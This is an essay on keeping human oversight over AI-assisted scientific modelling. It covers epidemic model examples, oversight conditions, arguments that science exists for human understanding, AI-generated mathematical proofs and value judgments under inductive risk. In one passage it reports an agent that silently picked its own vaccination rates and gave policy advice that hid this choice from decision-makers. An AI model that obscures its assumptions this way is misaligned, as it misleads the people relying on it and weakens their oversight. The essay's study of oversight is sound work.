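# Human control of AI-assisted scientific modelling: what meaningful oversight requires and how to keep it in practice

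## How scientific models are built, and where people can oversee AI in the process

A scientific model is a simplified description of some part of the world, usually a set of equations or a computer program, that researchers can run to work out what would happen if the description were right. Epidemiologists use models to project hospital admissions, ecologists use them to estimate how much fishing a population can sustain, and economists use them to compare untried taxes. Governments often act on the results, so it matters who made the choices in a model and whether anyone checked them.

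Until recently, people made nearly all of those choices. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (Vanhée and colleagues, 2025) reviews 22 studies from the literature up to March 2025 that used large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, in simulations of social behaviour. In 20 of them, the language model mainly supplied the behaviour of the simulated people. Only one study focused on having a language model write the simulation's code, and one on having it interpret the results.

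AI agents can now take a question in plain language and return a finished modelling study. These systems plan and carry out many steps on their own, using tools such as code and simulators. In *MorpheusAI* (Chandratre, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), agents built, ran and revised models of living tissue without human intervention. AI-assisted modelling is any scientific model building in which an AI system does some or all of the formulating, coding, fitting, testing or interpreting. Researchers disagree about how much of it people should control, and about what people must be able to do for their control to be real.

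### The modelling cycle

A modelling study goes through stages roughly in order, though modellers usually return to an earlier stage when they run into trouble at a late one. Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation*, place AI's possible roles at each stage on a continuum from assistant to near-complete replacement of the modeller.

Modelling starts with deciding what question the model should answer and for whom. At this stage, AI agents can summarise the literature, interview the people affected and propose research questions. Vanhée and colleagues warn that relying on agents too heavily may narrow the range of models people consider. In the fully automated studies published so far, a person still set the task.

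The next step is to choose the assumptions, meaning what to put in the model and what to leave out. EpiAgent, a system described in *Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling* (Datta, Guan and colleagues, 2026), searches a collection of epidemiological texts, then proposes the states of health a model should contain and the moves between them, with a justification for each move. The modeller's assumptions then need a formal structure. EpiAgent draws a diagram of boxes and arrows, tests it against fixed rules, redraws it if it fails, and derives the equations from the version that passes. The code is written next. If the program crashes, EpiAgent receives the error message and tries to fix the code.

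Calibration means setting the model's parameters so that its output matches data. In EpiAgent, an optimisation routine adjusts the disease parameters until simulated infections and deaths are close to the recorded ones. Validation means checking whether the model is good enough for its intended use. EpiAgent, which builds the model, also uses AI to validate it. One module checks that no group has a negative number of people and that the groups add up to the total population. Another checks whether the projections are plausible and differ between scenarios as they should.

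The remaining steps are interpreting the model's results and using them. In *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents*, Gozzi, Cattuto and Vespignani (2026) gave an agent a question about vaccination in Italy, and it returned results, a chart and policy advice. The average run took under ten minutes and cost about three dollars.

In that study, the prompt described a new respiratory virus, gave its main biological properties and set a limit of 55,000 hospital beds. It asked for a comparison of four strategies: no vaccination, a slow rollout, a rapid rollout, and a moderate rollout combined with temporary cuts in school and workplace contacts. The researchers deliberately left the vaccination rates and the timing and size of the contact cuts vague. When they ran the prompt four times, the agent built the same kind of model and derived the transmission rate by the same method each time, but it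 picked different vaccination rates, start dates and contact cuts.

In the run that Gozzi and colleagues print in full, the agent took "slow" to mean vaccinating 0.1% of people a day and "rapid" to mean 1%. Hospitals were over capacity for 29 days with slow rollout and 33 days with no vaccine, but never filled up with rapid rollout. The agent called the slow option "barely better than doing nothing" and advised investing in speed first. It added that its comparison with the combined strategy depended on the specific rates it had used. But a minister who read only the advice would not know that the agent had chosen the rate it called "slow".

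AI agents handle some of these stages better than others. *BEAMS* (Metcalf and Schoenberg, 2026) reports on a shared set of automated tests for AI modelling tools. The tools were better at discussing models and doing basic qualitative tasks than at causal reasoning or fixing errors in quantitative models, and no single language model performed best for every kind of tool.

### Mechanistic and predictive models

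A purely predictive model finds patterns in past data and extends them. It may be very accurate, but it may also be a black box, such as a large neural network whose inner workings no person can follow. A mechanistic model represents the processes thought to produce the phenomenon. In a model of an epidemic, for example, infectious people meet susceptible people, some of those meetings pass on the disease, and the infectious people recover after a while.

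The difference matters most when someone wants to predict the effect of an intervention. A mechanistic epidemic model has a parameter for contacts, which the modeller can lower to represent closing schools. A model that has only learned the shape of past case curves has no such parameter, and its good forecasts were made while schools were open, so they don't show that it can predict what happens when schools close. Datta and colleagues argue that black-box components can damage an epidemic model's scientific validity even when it fits the data accurately. In some hybrid models, a neural network sets the parameters of a mechanistic model. These hybrids fit complicated epidemics more flexibly but are harder to interpret.

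A reviewer can read a mechanistic model's assumptions, but this makes the model safer to hand over only if the reviewer looks at them, and most people look first at how well the model fits the data.

### Why a good fit is not enough

The simplest epidemic model divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infectious (I) and the recovered (R), hence the name SIR. Three equations describe how the groups change:

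dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the number of people one infectious person infects per day when everyone else is susceptible, and γ is the recovery rate, so the average infectious period is 1/γ days. At the start of an outbreak nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the middle equation reduces to dI/dt = (β − γ)I. Cases therefore grow exponentially at the rate r = β − γ.

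The reproduction number R0 is the average number of people one case infects in a fully susceptible population. It equals infections per day multiplied by days infectious, or β/γ. Since β = r + γ, this gives R0 = 1 + r/γ.

Suppose early case counts show a growth rate r of 0.1 a day, so cases double about once a week. This tells us that the difference between β and γ is 0.1, but not the value of either. If people stay infectious for 5 days, γ is 0.2, β must be 0.3, and R0 is 1.5. If they stay infectious for 10 days, γ is 0.1, β must be 0.2, and R0 is 2.

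The policy advice, however, differs between the two infectious periods. An epidemic stops growing when each case infects fewer than one other person, which happens once less than 1/R0 of the population remains susceptible. With a perfect vaccine, a country therefore has to immunise 1 − 1/R0 of its population, which is 33% for the shorter infectious period and 50% for the longer one. In a country the size of Italy, the difference is about ten million people.

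Changing the structure of the model has much the same effect as changing a parameter. Many diseases have a latent period, when an infected person cannot yet infect others. Modellers represent it by adding a fourth group, the exposed, to the model (SEIR). *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number* gives the corresponding formula, which works out as R0 = (1 + r/σ)(1 + r/γ) for a latent period of 1/σ days. With the same 5-day infectious period as before, adding a latent period of 3 days raises R0 from 1.5 to 1.95.

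| Model and assumption | Early growth per day | R0 | Vaccination threshold | Share eventually infected if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIR, infectious for 5 days | 0.1 | 1.5 | 33% | 58% |
| SIR, infectious for 10 days | 0.1 | 2.0 | 50% | 80% |
| SEIR, latent for 3 days, infectious for 5 | 0.1 | 1.95 | 49% | 78% |

(The last column solves the standard equation z = 1 − e^(−R0·z), where z is the share of people who ever catch the disease.)

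An agent could present any of these models with a chart showing that it fits the early data closely, and a reviewer who sees only the chart cannot tell which assumption the agent chose. The same problem arises outside invented examples. *Post-death Transmission of Ebola* (2014) considers slower growth, of 1/28 a day, and finds that models with reproduction numbers of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 fit the early data equally well but can diverge widely later. According to *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?*, the link between growth rate and reproduction number depends strongly on the distribution a modeller assumes for the generation time, which is the interval between one person's infection and the infections that person causes.

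The ambiguity ends as susceptible people run out, because the curves then bend at different points. A direct study of patients can settle the infectious period much sooner, but the decision about vaccines may come before either. In the meantime, a reviewer needs only the infectious period the agent used, the structure it assumed, and the sources for both.

### In, on and over the loop

People can stand in several positions relative to an automated process, and the usual names for these positions all refer to a loop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, which may help explain why people use it so loosely.

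*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human in the loop from a human on the loop by what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the process stops until the person contributes. With a human on the loop, the process continues and produces its result unless the person redirects or halts it. For example, a computer that acts only once somebody approves has a human in the loop. If the computer goes ahead unless that person objects within thirty seconds, the human is on the loop.

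In the epidemic example, an epidemiologist is in the loop if the agent cannot start calibration until she has approved the infectious period. Her approval is a decision gate, a fixed point that the work cannot pass until a named person decides. She is on the loop if the agent works overnight while she follows its log and can stop it.

A human over the loop is less closely involved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes this person as someone who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. A public health agency might tell its agents which questions to work on and what margin of error it will accept, then compare a season's forecasts with what occurred. Only this arrangement scales easily to thousands of models, but it finds individual mistakes late. A review at the end of the season would not help an agency that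 had already ordered vaccines for a third of the population when it needed enough for half.

Usage varies between fields. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, count staff who review an AI system's actions afterwards as on the loop, and Baum and Laux would classify both periodic review and limits set in advance the same way. Under Baum and Laux's scheme, a compulsory sign-off puts a human in the loop however routine it has become, because the label describes the person's place in the process and not how much attention they are paying.

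### What effective oversight requires

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that oversight is effective if and only if the overseer meets four conditions.

The overseer must have "sufficient causal power with regard to the system and its effects", as an epidemiologist does when she can send the model back. If her comments are only filed after the ministry has published, she has what the paper calls a pseudo-option, a choice that only seems to make a difference. The overseer also needs "suitable epistemic access to relevant aspects of the situation", which means knowing enough to see that something is wrong and how to fix it, though not perfect knowledge. A reviewer who has only a chart of the fit lacks this access, whatever her authority or training.

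The overseer also needs self-control, the ability to decide on a course of action and follow through with it. People can lose it when they are exhausted, or when the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to do the job. A scientist whose next grant depends on the model being published this month may have the power, information and self-control to oversee it properly, and still approve it without enough scrutiny.

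Sterz and colleagues note that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so in their account an effective overseer is morally responsible and has the right intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree but do not say how much is enough in a given setting. This is a gap for modelling, because a classroom exercise and a national vaccination plan require different degrees of effectiveness. Their focus on risk also leaves out whether anyone understands the result, which scientists tend to care about. Philosophers have proposed two further conditions to address this. Tracking ties a model to the standards its scientific community accepts, and tracing requires that at least one scientist can follow how the model reached its result.

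Meeting the conditions takes organisation as well as character. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity, so somebody must assign it, train people for it and give them time to do it. They warn that a badly designed arrangement can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, goes further and treats the human check as another stage of verification, whose reliability has to be established like that of any other stage.

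People who agree on all of this can still disagree about what to do. Some hold that humans must keep control of scientific modelling however capable AI becomes. Others would let an AI agent take over a stage once its measured reliability there is high enough. Both groups tend to favour the usual arrangement, in which an AI system does the work and a person checks it. A third group argues that this arrangement does not work.

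## The argument that science exists for human understanding

Many arguments for keeping people in control of AI-assisted modelling start from the mistakes AI systems make, so they weaken as the systems improve. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) look for an argument that would still hold. They ask the reader to imagine an oracle that answers any question correctly but never explains its answers. People would use the answers, and Heidari and Mohseni think they should. But nobody could explain why a vaccine from the oracle works, or continue the research if the oracle went away.

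### The argument step by step

1. Assume that AI beats human researchers at the main tasks of science: it makes fewer mistakes, shows less bias and works more efficiently. This assumption is about competence only, and leaves open whether an AI system's goals match people's.

2. Knowledge differs from understanding. An epidemiologist can come to know that a vaccine will halve hospital admissions because a reliable source tells her so. To understand it, she has to grasp for herself how vaccination brings admissions down. One indispensable aim of science is understanding, and an archive of correct findings that nobody can explain does not meet that aim.

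3. Understanding has three dimensions. Comprehension is the ability to explain a claim, along with its assumptions, methods and limits. Critical assessment is the ability to challenge the claim and reject it if necessary. Capability retention is the community's ability to go on doing the work without depending wholly on a particular AI system. Heavy reliance on AI threatens critical assessment and capability retention most, because people can often still comprehend a result that they could not have challenged or produced.

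4. Understanding has to be collective. No single person grasps all of a large climate model, and specialists can each hold a part. But some human must hold each part, and the community as a whole must be able to check and contest the result.

5. Understanding has to be durable, which means that each generation of researchers passes the ability on to the next. Storing the results is not enough, because people cannot write down all of the skills involved.

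6. There are three reasons to want this kind of understanding. The intrinsic rationale is that understanding is an achievement worth having for its own sake. The instrumental rationale is that a community needs it to anticipate, diagnose and correct failures, including failures of the AI systems it relies on. The self-determination rationale is that a society governs its world only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and they cannot contest what they do not understand.

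7. Researchers should therefore hand a task over to AI only if their field can still make sense of the results on its own, stand behind them and challenge them, and will not lose the skills this takes.

This conclusion is one part of a two-part test, the part that concerns human understanding. The other part requires accountable humans to judge which questions matter and what findings mean for people.

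The part of the argument about understanding applies to the research community as a whole, not to each researcher. Heidari and Mohseni object to delegation that leaves nobody with that understanding. A modeller could therefore let an agent write the code for an epidemic model, as long as people in the field can explain and contest the results and new researchers still learn how such code works. Researchers may also use AI to learn.

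As some evidence that skills are at risk, they cite an experiment in which AI assistance impaired people's later understanding of a new programming library and their ability to debug code, and saved no significant time. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, also worries about incentives. If an AI system does in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, an institution has a reason to hire fewer students. Output rises at first, but eventually the field runs short of people who know enough to correct the AI.

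Heidari and Mohseni disclose that they used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, heavily in writing the paper. Claude identified four of the main objections and suggested the wording of the two-part test, which Heidari adopted with minor changes. This is consistent with their position, since the thesis and the first draft were Heidari's own work and both take responsibility for the result. Readers can't tell from the finished text which ideas were Claude's, and this difficulty is why Heidari and Mohseni would rather test whether researchers can defend their work than police how they produced it.

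### If AI were reliable and aligned

Heidari and Mohseni expect their argument to hold however good AI becomes, but the instrumental rationale depends partly on doubts about AI that better evidence could remove. AI that is accurate today may fail in a new domain or pursue goals that people do not share. Ruling out both requires a check that does not rely entirely on the systems being examined, and for now such a check needs humans who understand the subject. Heidari and Mohseni accept that the instrumental rationale would be weaker if someone solved alignment and could verify the solution. This would not affect the intrinsic and self-determination rationales.

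That would leave the understanding half of the test less well supported than they suggest. They base it on the intrinsic and instrumental rationales, and use self-determination to support the half about human direction. Without the instrumental rationale, the requirement to understand depends mainly on the claim that understanding is valuable in itself. Self-determination gives it some support, since people need to understand their options to choose between them, but a public choosing a vaccination policy needs much less understanding than a scientist building the model. Part of the instrumental rationale would also survive, because even a perfectly reliable AI system can become unavailable if its owner withdraws it or the network fails, and a community that has kept its skills can then carry on.

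Some philosophers and scientists deny that understanding is a separate aim. The philosopher Alexander Bird, as Heidari and Mohseni report, holds that scientific progress is the accumulation of knowledge, so every correct new result is progress whether or not anyone can explain it. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, cite scientists who would put accurate prediction ahead of accurate causal explanation. People who hold these views can still want explanations as a means to further knowledge or better predictions, but they have little reason to wait for explanations if AI gets the knowledge faster without them.

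Heidari and Mohseni answer Bird by citing another philosopher, Finnur Dellsén, who holds that progress consists in increased understanding. This states the rival position without refuting Bird's, and they refer readers to the philosophical literature for a fuller treatment. Their case is stronger where it doesn't depend on the intrinsic rationale. Jeannot compares opaque theories to the moves of a chess engine, which even grandmasters cannot always explain and which people trust because the engine wins. But the result of a chess game is soon known, and an engine can play millions of games, whereas a country goes through a particular epidemic once. Jeannot adds that scientists use theories they can follow to find errors, form new hypotheses by analogy and connect findings across fields. Someone who cares only about knowledge has reason to want scientists to do this work, at least until AI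 can demonstrably do it alone.

### Four objections

The most serious objection is that if AI working alone could find a cure years earlier, people would die while researchers insisted on leading the work. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their framework governs what enters the scientific record as understood, and does not stop anyone from using a treatment that works. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding its mechanism, and they still use lithium that way. Heidari and Mohseni also argue that when people deploy what nobody understands, they lose the ability to anticipate and correct the consequences. They concede that explaining results that already work takes resources away from finding new ones.

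This reply works well for drugs, because a clinical trial tests a drug independently of whoever or whatever proposed it. It works less well for models that guide policy, because no government can run a trial of a national vaccination plan before adopting it. Acting too quickly on such a model can do harm, just as delay can. In the earlier example, the wrong infectious period would leave a country the size of Italy about ten million immunisations short. So the objection shows that requiring understanding has drawbacks, which may sometimes be too great, but it doesn't show that speed should always take priority.

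Another objection is that scientists have always relied on other people's expertise, so relying on AI is nothing new. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when a modeller trusts a virologist, someone in the community has the understanding, and others can question that person and hold them to account. If no human understands an AI system's output, the community lacks that understanding. Their point about questioning is weak, since people can question AI systems too and often get useful answers. Their point about missing understanding is much stronger, because the modeller can in principle learn what the virologist knows from someone who has already learned it, whereas a result that no human has ever understood has to be worked out for the first time. This answers the objection for anyone who thinks the community should understand its results, but it won't persuade someone who thinks reliability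 is enough.

One objection is that if AI systems counted as members of the scientific community, their understanding would be part of the community's. Heidari and Mohseni reply that it still would not be human understanding, which their principle requires, and that understanding serves human ends only when humans hold it. They add that current AI systems have no reputation at stake and that the community cannot sanction them as it sanctions its members, though they allow that this may change.

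This is the least persuasive of their replies because it nearly assumes what it needs to prove. An AI system that understands epidemics could serve human ends by predicting them and explaining them on request, even if no human understood them. The reply is more convincing when it argues that people need understanding to contest claims. People who understand nothing about epidemics would have to take the AI's word that its critics were wrong, which would leave them little control over a policy they had to live under.

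The last of the four objections is that science loses understanding all the time. Few researchers compute by hand what their statistical software computes, and science has carried on. Heidari and Mohseni reply that understanding is a matter of degree, and that a practice should be judged by whether it moves the community towards understanding or away from it. When individuals stopped doing a task in the past, the understanding usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers and teachers. Earlier tools also automated particular steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can carry out the whole research cycle, including the criticism that would otherwise expose its errors. Their example is the 1970s proof of the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. The proof relied on a computer to check more cases than any person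 could, and mathematicians came to accept it partly because humans had designed the strategy and could understand the program.

The history of mathematics is messier than this reply implies. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry, took many years and tens of thousands of pages, and according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, no human had fully understood it. In November 2026 the startup Axiom Math used AI to turn the proof into a form that a computer could check, and found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers. Mathematicians had therefore relied for years on work they had not fully checked, and AI improved the checking. This is compatible with Heidari and Mohseni's argument, because they allow understanding to be partial and spread across many people. But if the important question is whether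 understanding is growing or shrinking, someone needs to measure it, and a field can't do that by asking its members how well they understand their work.

### Illusions of understanding

Messeri, an anthropologist, and Crockett, a psychologist, use the term "illusion of understanding" for people's belief that they understand more about the world than they do. In one experiment they review, participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported, without any basis, that they understood it better themselves. In other studies, people who looked up explanations on the internet mistook access to information for their own knowledge, and students who answered test questions with AI assistance overestimated what they knew.

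Messeri and Crockett describe three illusions that they expect to affect science done with AI:

- In the illusion of explanatory depth, a scientist believes that she understands a phenomenon more deeply than she does. She may, for example, use a model built for prediction as if it explained the phenomenon, although even the most accurate predictive model may bear little relation to the process that produced the data.
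- In the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists believe that they are testing the full range of hypotheses when they are testing only those that suit AI tools.
- In the illusion of objectivity, they believe that an AI tool has no standpoint, or represents every standpoint, when it carries those of its developers and its training data.

In epidemic modelling, for example, AI could narrow the range of models in use. The agent that Gozzi and colleagues tested built the same kind of model on every run. If four public health agencies each asked it for a projection, they might take the similar answers as independent confirmation. Messeri and Crockett call such uniformity a scientific monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to disease. In Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*,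 Crockett points out that when many fields use the same underlying AI model, an error in it can affect all of them.

Messeri and Crockett argue that better AI would not remove these illusions, because the illusions come from how people extend trust. A more convincing system might even make them worse. This argument is compatible with Heidari and Mohseni's assumption of superior AI, since people can have an illusion of understanding about a correct answer as easily as a wrong one. However, much of the evidence comes from online participants and students, and Messeri and Crockett leave open whether scientists' expertise protects them from illusions about their own field. Even so, the evidence is a good reason to require a modeller to show that she understands an AI-built model, rather than take her word for it.

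### Verified and understood findings

Heidari and Mohseni expect AI to produce correct results faster than people can absorb them, and they want the scientific record to show the difference. A verified finding is a claim whose correctness someone has checked by methods the community accepts, such as replication or formal proof. An understood finding is a verified finding that members of the community can also explain, defend and contest. They propose four rules for managing the gap between the two:

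- A paper reporting a result that AI found should state whether any human can explain why the result holds.
- An argument that relies on a finding nobody understands should say so, so that later work does not treat the finding as understood.
- Funders should pay for the work of turning verified findings into understood ones, and institutions should give credit for it as research in its own right.
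- This work should begin with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that bear on what people should pursue.

People may act on a verified finding before anyone understands it, as doctors do with lithium, without needing an exception to the rules. Heidari and Mohseni reserve their exception, the urgent-need track, for research that skips the work of understanding altogether. Scientists might, for example, hand both the investigation and the interpretation to AI because a faster result would save many lives. The stakes must be exceptional, and the people affected, or their legitimate representatives, must decide democratically to suspend the requirement for understanding. Researchers must disclose the suspension, and understanding the results later must be a priority. Humans must also keep directing the research throughout.

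The obvious use for this track is a fast epidemic, where the democratic condition is difficult to meet in practice. At the growth rate used earlier, 0.1 a day, cases multiply about twentyfold in a month. A parliament that started debating after the outbreak began could easily finish too late, so a country that wanted to use the track would probably have to agree on the terms in advance.

### The mathematics OpenAI released in October 2026

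Mathematics is the clearest case, because a computer can establish that a result is correct without any person understanding it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, produced by an AI model it had not made public. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains that many of the proofs were written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%, while Quanta Magazine puts it at about a third.

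One of the papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for a whole family of optimisation problems, improving even slightly on a standard method's approximation is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. The proof has a Lean certificate, but the day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that humans appeared to have understood almost none of the new proofs. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first impressions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards this result for much of her career. She found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help and its central construction bizarre. When she asked Astra, another OpenAI model, to state two of the properties she needed, it pieced them together from claims scattered across the paper.

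So this finding was verified before it was understood. A mathematician who checks every line of a proof may learn that the theorem is true without learning why. An expert was using AI to understand the proof, and Heidari and Mohseni have no objection to that, since they care whether people end up understanding the result. In their terms, mathematicians would comprehend the proof once they could explain it and identify its key ideas, and critical assessment would mean being able to critique it. To show capability retention, they would have to reproduce the argument without AI and extend its methods to new problems.

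How much effort people need to understand a proof depends on how close it is to work they already know. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognises one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems. An earlier OpenAI proof started from where the computer scientist Henry Yuen had got to in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes the proof is correct because it has a Lean version, but he expects to need some time to digest it. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding major AI results, much as Heidari and Mohseni's rules would have funders do. But the pace is daunting, as the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

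Even when a perfect proof checker has verified a proof, people must still judge what it establishes. A committee of physicists chaired by David Gross reviewed another OpenAI proof, which establishes that Yang–Mills theory, a description of the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, found that the hard question was whether the theorem proved was the one announced. OpenAI's first formal theorem was a little too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

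### Simulation models, which no proof checker can verify

Heidari and Mohseni list large-scale simulation studies alongside mathematics as work that AI can now do almost entirely. But a proof often separates into a short statement that people can read and a long argument that a computer can check. One of the October papers proves a result about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced. The paper is 199 pages long, but according to Leech and colleagues, the formal statement of the result takes nine lines.

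A simulation has no equivalent of the nine lines, because its assumptions are spread through the structure, parameters and code, and any of them may decide the answer. A computer can test whether the code implements the equations correctly, and a second team can rerun the code and get the same numbers, but neither check shows that the equations describe the epidemic. Comparing the output with data helps, but the models in the earlier table matched the same early growth and still gave different answers for how many people to vaccinate. Calling a simulation "verified" therefore tells readers little unless they also know which checks it passed and for what use.

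For every model an agent builds, someone has to ask the question that Douglas and colleagues had to settle, which is whether the model that ran represents what the user meant to ask. In the Italian study, the agent chose what a "slow" rollout meant, so even flawless code would not have shown that the model matched the user's question.

Checking a simulation thus takes some understanding of it. A reviewer who knows why the infectious period affects the reproduction number will ask where the agent got its value for that period, but one who knows only that the curve fits has no reason to ask. So even a follower of Bird has a reason to want people who understand epidemic models. That reason is strongest for questions such as what would happen if schools closed, because a country that keeps its schools open never finds out whether the model's answer was right. It is weaker for weekly forecasts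 of hospital admissions, because anyone can compare them with actual admissions and build up a record of their accuracy.

If we assume superior AI, a second AI system could also check the infectious period and try many more alternative model structures than a human reviewer could. That would be useful, but how much it proved would depend on how independent the second system was of the first. If both systems were trained on the same literature and had the same tendencies, they could make the same mistake, and a community without its own understanding would have trouble noticing.

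Heidari and Mohseni's labels could work for modelling with little change. A health agency publishing an agent's projection would state whether any person can explain why rapid vaccination keeps hospitals below capacity. An economist who used the projected admissions to cost the plan would repeat the statement. A modeller who can explain each equation may still be unable to explain the result, because simple rules can interact in ways that nobody expects. Heidari and Mohseni hold that understanding shows in the ability to explain, predict and contest claims, which suggests a test. A reviewer could change one assumption, such as the infectious period, and ask the modeller which way the result will move, and why, before anyone reruns the program.

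## The argument from values and responsibility

A modeller who can predict which way a result will move, and explain why, still has to recommend something. In the epidemic example, she may understand how the infectious period affects the number of people to immunise, but not yet be able to tell whether it is 5 days or 10. The minister has to order vaccine anyway. How much to order depends partly on how bad it would be to order too little or too much, and epidemiology alone cannot settle that. According to the argument from values, people must still make certain choices and answer for them, even if AI becomes better than people at every technical part of modelling.

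### How sure is sure enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make ethical judgments in the course of doing science, and not only when they pick a topic. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

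Another philosopher, Carl Hempel, used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one, as Heather Douglas explains in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Nobody can write a sensible rule for accepting hypotheses without deciding how bad each of these errors is.

A little algebra gives such a rule. Let p be the probability that the hypothesis is true. Let C_fp be the cost of acting on it when it is false (a false positive), and C_fn the cost of failing to act when it is true (a false negative), each measured against what the right decision would have cost. Someone who acts is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_fp. The expected cost of not acting is p × C_fn. Acting is the better choice when

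(1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_fn

Adding p × C_fp to both sides gives C_fp < p × (C_fp + C_fn), and therefore

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If acting on a false hypothesis is as bad as failing to act on a true one, one should act when the hypothesis is more likely true than false. If failing to act would be nine times worse, a 10% chance that it is true is enough.

Suppose the infectious period is either 5 or 10 days. Acting on the hypothesis that it is 10 means ordering vaccine for half the population of a country the size of Italy instead of a third. If the hypothesis is false, about ten million more people are vaccinated than the country needed to stop the epidemic. If it is true and the ministry has ordered for only a third, the epidemic still grows. By the standard equation for the final size of an epidemic, with a third of the population immune from the start, about 30% of the population, or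 18 million people, would catch the disease.

Someone now has to weigh infections against needless immunisations. If the disease is severe, the ministry might consider one infection as bad as five needless immunisations. If the disease is mild and another country badly needs the vaccine, it might consider one needless immunisation as bad as three infections.

| | Cost of wrongly ordering for half | Cost of wrongly ordering for a third | Order for half if p is above |
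|---|---|---|---|
| Severe disease, plentiful vaccine (counted in needless immunisations) | 10 million | 90 million | 10% |
| Mild disease, scarce vaccine (counted in infections) | 30 million | 18 million | 62.5% |

If the evidence indicates a 30% chance of a 10-day period, the ministry should order for half the population in the severe case and for a third in the mild one, even though the epidemic curve and the probability are the same in both.

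An agent could do this calculation faster than any official, but the order it recommends depends on how infections are weighed against doses. If nobody specifies that weighting, the agent still uses one in effect when it recommends an order. People who treat the recommendation as neutral information may then adopt values they never chose. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes this risk for AI advice in general.

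Douglas extends the argument to choices that scientists make long before they accept a conclusion. Her main example is research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Regulators relied heavily on a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who dosed rats for two years and then looked for tumours. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of female rats' livers three times between 1978 and 1990, with different results. In the last evaluation, seven experts struggled to agree on how to classify the abnormalities and resorted to majority voting. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will tend to make dioxin look safer than it is, while calling them all cancerous will tend to make it look more dangerous.

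The scientists also had to choose a model of how the dose relates to cancer. Some assumed that dioxin causes no cancer below a certain dose, and others assumed that the risk shrinks with the dose but that no dose is completely safe. The study could not show which assumption was right, because a group of 50 rats is too small to reveal a one-percentage-point rise in cancer. Countries that assumed a safe dose set acceptable levels of dioxin about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States.

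Douglas argues that scientists may use values to weigh the consequences of being wrong, but never as evidence that a claim is true. She also thinks scientists can leave social values aside when there is virtually no chance of error, or when an error would affect nothing outside the research itself.

### A model needs a purpose

Nearly every model contains simplifications that its builders know to be false, so asking whether the whole model is true makes little sense. The philosopher Wendy Parker argues in *Model Evaluation* (2020) that people should instead ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. In her main definition, a model is adequate for a purpose in a given type of use if using it that way is very likely to achieve the purpose.

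Adequacy in this sense depends not only on how well the model matches the world but also on who uses it, by what method and in what circumstances. A very accurate model may fail to explain anything to people who can't follow its equations. Parker describes researchers who compared water policies for the Rhine delta. They needed a model that ran quickly enough to try many policies, and they valued its transparency because they wanted to explore the options with the people involved.

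Parker's view explains why the same assumption about the infectious period can be harmless in one study and dangerous in another. Either value will do for forecasting next week's cases early in the outbreak, but neither is adequate by itself for deciding how much vaccine to order. An agent therefore has to know what the model is for before it can decide whether to take a value from a textbook and move on. When nobody can show that a model is adequate for the purpose people care about most, Parker suggests looking for an easier purpose that is still useful. A model that can't predict how much vaccine the country needs may still show that the country could need enough for half the population.

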